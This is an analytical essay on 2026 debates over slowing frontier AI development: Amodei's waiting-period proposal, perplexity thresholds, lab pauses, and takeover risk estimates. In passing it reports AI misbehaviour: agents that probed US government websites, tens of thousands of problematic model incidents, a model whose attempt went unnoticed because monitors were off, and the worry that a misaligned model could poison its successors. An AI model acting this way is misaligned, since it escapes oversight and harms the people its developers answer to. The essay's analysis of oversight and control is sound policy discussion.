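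Coxon had been at Anthropic only since July and had not worked on safety, so his testimony alone would not carry much weight, and the replies from people still at the company matter more. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger admitted the company doesn't yet have a plan to prevent this. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though he rejects a ban.

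Paul Christiano gives the highest estimates of near-term risk. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. In a lecture in Toronto in November, he described an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

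Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if companies go at full speed without precautions. He also sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless they slow down. If all of the risk comes from superintelligence, these figures imply that people would lose control in more than 30 percent of the cases where it arrives.

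These numbers are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. Hubinger's 10 percent is the risk of extinction within a decade, while Christiano's is the risk within a year of a takeover that many people might survive. Christiano's view has also changed markedly. In 2018 he expected AI to transform the economy for years before superintelligence arrived. Superintelligence in 2027, after decades of ordinary economic growth, would be hard to reconcile with that forecast. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cites METR's findings and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month.

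Christiano's proposal is also more specific than Amodei's. He thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion may want to stop because its models are becoming dangerous, but if a rival can steal the models or the methods behind them, stopping only lets the rival take the lead. The company therefore has to fix its security beforehand, which Christiano thinks would take months, possibly six to twelve. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their work on algorithms. He admits that few people share his view.

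### Why speed would be dangerous

These warnings combine several arguments, and most of them work without an intelligence explosion.

Amodei's main argument is that safety research takes time. Speed alone doesn't make this a problem, because AI could speed up safety research as well. Suppose that at today's pace, dangerous capabilities are G years away and the work needed to control them will take N years. If AI makes capabilities research m times as fast and safety research s times as fast, the safety work is ready in time only if

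N/s ≤ G/m.

If dangerous systems are four years away at today's pace and the safety work will take three, the safety work finishes a year early. But if AI doubles the speed of capabilities research and speeds up safety research by only 30 percent, the dangerous systems arrive in two years and the safety work takes 2.3. METR estimates that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of capabilities research at Anthropic. The argument therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, only that AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research and that the two timelines are fairly close today.

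It is uncertain whether AI will help safety research less than it helps capabilities research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already outdone human experts on one safety research problem. But AI improves fastest at tasks with a clear score, and nobody can reliably score a superhuman system's honesty. Christiano expects better grading of models' behaviour to help for the next few generations. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. The safety of the process would then depend on the systems people were trying to control.

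The same pace also gives safety researchers new things to study. Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause implies that an extra year is worth more when models are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then learn more from them. A company that slowed down too early could waste time it needs later. This objection doesn't apply to people who think dangerous models are less than a year away, but it matters if they are wrong.

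By contrast, a high degree of automation can weaken human oversight even if progress never speeds up, because oversight depends on how much of the research people still do and understand. Engineers at Anthropic now merge about eight times as much code as they did before 2025, so they can spend only about an eighth as long checking each line unless they devote more of their day to checking. As people do less of the research themselves, they may also lose the expertise to recognise mistakes.

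Speed makes the loss of oversight more dangerous because a flaw can spread through more generations of models before anyone finds it. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned model could "poison" the development of its successors. If such a flaw takes six months to find, developers who build a new generation every three months will have built two more with the flawed model's help, while developers who build one every five weeks will have built five.

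Some evidence suggests that control is already imperfect. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models acted in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real harm, and the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many times the models ran. Companies can use AI to check AI, which would let oversight grow with the volume of work, but Chan and colleagues say doing this reliably is an unsolved problem.

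A third concern is that governments and other institutions react slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, while two hobbits try to get him to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down. His premise is that AI can create a danger faster than institutions can respond. This could be true without progress accelerating, as long as it remains fast, whether that means a century of technological progress within a decade or just today's pace. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would give institutions more time to deal with job losses, but not with attackers.

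The mismatch varies with the kind of danger. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. A model that can help design a pathogen might also arrive before the safeguards against misusing it. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to be more evenly matched in computing, where both can move at the speed of AI. Amodei's botnet is therefore a less obvious example of this argument than a pandemic, although organisations still have to install the repairs that AI finds.

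Finally, a small lead could turn into decisive power. This argument needs the strongest premise about speed. Under steady exponential growth, a company or country that is three months ahead stays ahead by a constant factor. If AI doubles in ability every six months, that factor is about 1.4. Under the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the factor is

1 + L/T,

where L is the rival's delay and T is the time left until the formula reaches infinity. With a delay of three months, the leader is 1.25 times as capable with a year to go and four times as capable with a month to go. The advantage grows even though the rival never falls further behind in time.

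A large one-off jump in the pace of progress would also make a lead of a few months matter far more. Nobody knows how large an advantage would have to be to be decisive, and the answer depends on what the leader uses it for. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, most plausibly in cyberspace. They also worry that someone with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize power.

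A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead through an intelligence explosion has a reason to attack or threaten it first. That expectation could therefore cause a conflict even if no explosion ever happens.

The leader keeps its advantage only if others can't copy or steal what it has. Theft would limit any one group's power, but it would also prevent the leader from slowing down safely, which is why Christiano wants companies to improve their security first. Better security would give the leader more time to be careful, but would make a careless leader more dangerous to everyone else.

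## Whether calls to slow down are sincere, sufficient and workable

On 30 November, eleven weeks after his first essay on pacing, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a federal law for the most advanced AI and describes what Anthropic has begun to do without one. Some critics doubt that he means it. Others think he asks for far too little, or that slowing down is a mistake or can't be done.

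### Five principles and a speed limit

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay. It would rest on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release or an internal training run if the risk is unacceptable.
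3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company has to wait before using it to improve later models.
5. **Pacing.** Companies can't train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

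The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei points out that AI companies have used AI to improve AI for years, for example to write code that filters training data. He calls the other extreme "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), where models would build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and says it would be dangerous for any company to do it. To separate the two, he suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

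Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod" for the loop of AI automation. In a reactor, control rods absorb neutrons, so each neutron leads to fewer new ones. A waiting period delays each improvement without making it smaller, which is more like the delayed neutrons that slowed the reaction in Yudkowsky's Chicago example. With a 60-day wait, a chain of models that each help build the next can grow by at most six models a year. This limit rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but progress could still be very fast if each model brought a large gain.

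To enforce the wait, someone has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that all developers could share. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. If it gives the correct token a probability p each time, then

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5, although they show competitors where the company stands. Kaplan (2026) did the same for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits and not cross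 each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Perplexity doesn't capture anything developers do to a model after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this matters, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75. If the same is true of the leading companies, a complete freeze on perplexity would only about halve the speed of progress. At Anthropic, where METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, a freeze would return it to about its early 2025 level. Companies would also put more effort into the later stages of training if those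 were the only way forward.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. It calls for "evolving limits" on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for companies to show that safeguards are in place before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes has a point if each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, but the criticism is too harsh if an outsider decides.

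### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which Amodei calls an experiment. During those two weeks, the company won't use a new frontier model for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the other steps. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

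The pause in releases protects the public from misuse but does little to slow self-improvement, because Anthropic can still use unreleased models to do its research. The postponed training run and the 14-day wait are the steps that could slow it.

### Whether the worry is self-interested

A company can profit from sounding worried, because calling a product dangerous advertises its power and expensive rules can keep smaller competitors out. In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. Amodei himself mentioned accusations of hype and regulatory capture in September.

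The charge about small competitors doesn't fit the November proposal well, because the rules would apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals. A speed limit could still favour whichever company is ahead when it takes effect, and Anthropic is among the leaders.

Anthropic's conduct gives the critics stronger evidence. In the same autumn that Amodei called for a slowdown, METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, as ABC News reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. It then raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, as Nolan (2026) reports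 in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Most of the period METR's finding covers came before the September essay, so it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its own advice. The share offering matters more, since it gave Anthropic many new owners who expect growth. Anthropic adopted 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap partly to pressure from investors.

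A company's private lobbying is another test of its sincerity. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The November essay is stricter on each disputed point.

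| Question | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test the models? | Evaluators who need no licence | Government agencies, or organisations that they license |
| When can the government block a model? | When it proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court | When the risk to the public is unacceptable, after a defined administrative process |
| Can states pass stricter laws? | The bill would override some of them | Yes, in most areas |

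Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The company may have listened, or it may ask for less when it expects nobody to be watching. The text its lobbyists support next year will help show which explanation is right.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay, which makes it harder to apply the usual argument that a costly action is a sincere one. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that better security was worth the wait. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which, but the delay has not visibly hurt the company so far.

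OpenAI has gone further in one respect by stopping training already under way. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause in August, after the July attack on Hugging Face. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reported that OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company promised a monitoring system that would raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. Its researchers had taken about a week to notice the Hugging Face attack (杨, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*). OpenAI already had tools that could have detected what the model was trying to do, but had underestimated the model and left them off.

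OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it covers, so it is a real expense. The pause also came as investors complained that OpenAI was growing much more slowly than Anthropic, which could suggest that the company was sincere. Some people online instead found the timing suspicious, and wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company paused for safety or because a run was going badly.

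Later events fit either reading. By 11 September, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, one of the models it had paused. Around then, Altman told staff he wanted to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company with that kind of shortage loses less than its rivals if everyone pauses.

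Two weeks later OpenAI halted training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. In a statement quoted by Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. By mid-November it had released a newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI evidently will interrupt its work after an incident, but it alone decided when it was confident enough to continue.

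None of this proves that the worry is a pose. Amodei and Altman can be both worried and self-interested, and most of the employees who signed the July petition have little to gain from marketing. Actions that cost the companies something, and that outsiders can check, would be better evidence than further essays:

- Anthropic lengthens its 14-day wait towards 60 days even if no rival adopts one.
- Anthropic keeps its next training run on hold past January if the safety work is unfinished, and lets its embedded evaluators report on what was missing.
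- Anthropic lets METR finish checking how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, which the company cut short in October.
- Anthropic lobbies for a bill with the licensed testers and blocking powers that the leaked one lacked.
- OpenAI states in advance which safeguards would end a pause, and an outsider confirms that they work.

If either company dropped its limits as soon as a rival released a better model, that would be strong evidence on the other side.

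### Whether pacing is enough

Sincere people can still propose too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay but disagrees with its central hope. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and was one of the co-authors of AI 2027. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and mentions agreements with other countries only sparingly. Lifland's argument against this has three steps:

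1. Nobody is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Making the risk very small will therefore take many years.
2. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China.
3. So a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small probably requires an agreement with China.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so only the first step is in dispute. He says he believes that people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The complaint is fair, since Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, admits that the company has no plan yet for preventing the worst outcome. Lifland hasn't shown that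 the work will take many years either, but Amodei has more to prove because he promises that the risk will be very small, while Lifland doubts it.

Lifland also uses a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much delay the specific measures would cause. Gould and Bostock (2026) independently ran the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and got similar results.

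| Waiting period | Delay until AI does all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new model. It is shorter than all the waits added together because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the simpler assumption that all progress stops during each wait. If six more generations of models remain before people lose control, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days.

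These delays are medians from an uncertain model, and the two studies' agreement means little because both use that model. But the delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. At the ratio of 126 days of delay for a 60-day wait, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months for every model, and gaining two would take almost a year. Amodei would presumably reply that the agency could lengthen the wait, and that under his fifth principle, dangerous models could be held back for as long as necessary.

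In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in pretraining matters even less, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The two statements are compatible, because a delay can use up much of a company's lead while barely postponing dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is half its lead. But its researchers will keep finding better methods during the delay, so the model it trains in January will be better than the one it would have trained in November.

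Lifland favours a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research over capability thresholds. A threshold depends on someone judging that a model is safe enough, which he thinks nobody can yet do without dispute. A cap also avoids the argument over whether labour can replace experiments, because it would limit both automated researchers and experiments.

Lifland's own plan is to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard for an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume their research, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei now proposes something close to that fallback, but Lifland wants to find out first whether something better is available.

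Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first, and that the benefits of AI are too great to give up. In June, Anthropic had said that it would support a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Such an agreement would address the worry about authoritarian rivals, but not the objection about lost benefits.

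Häggström wants companies to stop whatever their rivals do, on the principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Supporters call this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". If one of several evenly matched companies stopped, the others would reach the same point a few months later, so nearly all of the benefit would have to come from the alarm its decision caused. A leading company that gave up tens of billions of dollars in revenue might well cause great alarm, but none has tried it.

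### Whether slowing down is wrong or impossible

Donald Trump is the most powerful opponent of slowing down. He believes fears about AI are overblown, according to Condon, and told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's first essay, which the heads of Anthropic's rivals endorsed. Huang has a financial interest too, since Nvidia sells more chips when AI develops faster.

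The moral argument against delay is that people will die waiting for cures. Amodei takes it seriously. Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half the world's total. If N is the number of people alive and a delay of D years reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by Δp, the delay saves more lives than it costs when

Δp × N > 30 million × D.

With eight billion people, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay has to reduce it by almost 4 points. Hubinger puts the risk within the next decade above 10 percent, so by his estimate even a long slowdown could be justified if it removed a good part of that risk. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand should oppose both delays. The argument from cures therefore depends mostly on how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce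 it.

The objection that slowing AI would delay medical advances is weaker against Amodei's speed limit than against a long pause. During the waiting period, a company couldn't use its new model to improve later ones, but the rule wouldn't stop anyone from using it to look for drugs. The rule would slow medical progress only by delaying later models.

Opponents also argue that rivals won't slow down. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reports, even though its co-founder, Hassabis, had endorsed the direction of Amodei's first essay. That is why Amodei now wants a law. But no American law binds China, and Trump's two reasons for refusing to slow down conflict, because a country has room to be careful if it leads by a lot but not if it is barely ahead. Amodei thinks America's lead is large enough for reasonable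 precautions, and wants to protect it with tighter controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz names three bills in Congress that would tighten them.

Another objection, from people who share some of the builders' fears, is that a coordinated slowdown could concentrate power. Altman and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent such concentration. They still think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". If a few companies agreed on how fast to advance, even for the sake of safety, they would be doing something competition law usually forbids. A public agency that set the limits would avoid a private cartel, but it would hold a great deal of power itself.

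Verifying a slowdown is the hardest practical problem. Inside one company it looks manageable, because evaluators with an employee's access could check which model did which job. Even there, safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work, because a new model that helps make its successors more reliable during the waiting period also makes them more useful.

Verifying a slowdown is much harder between countries. In June, Anthropic pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, and said that companies would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Inspectors can count missiles, but a better training method would be harder to detect because it fits in a small file. Chips are easier to count, which is another argument for Lifland's caps. The difficulty of verification counts most against limits on software progress, which could drive an intelligence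 explosion.

### Where governments stand

Trump's position is more complicated than his remark about brakes suggests. In September he agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Amodei applauds a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents, and says a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. As Condon describes it, the agreement with Xi doesn't limit training in either country. It does give them a way to warn each other, which a later agreement on pace would need.

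Congress has not passed a law of the kind Amodei wants, and states have led so far. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects calls for restrictions to grow as the balance of power in Washington shifts after the November elections. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says that companies that comply with it should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness.

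Britain has proposed the most ambitious international step. On the day both companies published their essays, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) says Britain will use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

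Those aims resemble Amodei's first three principles but omit his speed limit and capability thresholds, so countries could sign the compact without slowing anything down. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which any agreement on pace would need, but it works by consensus, so either could block a speed limit. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September.
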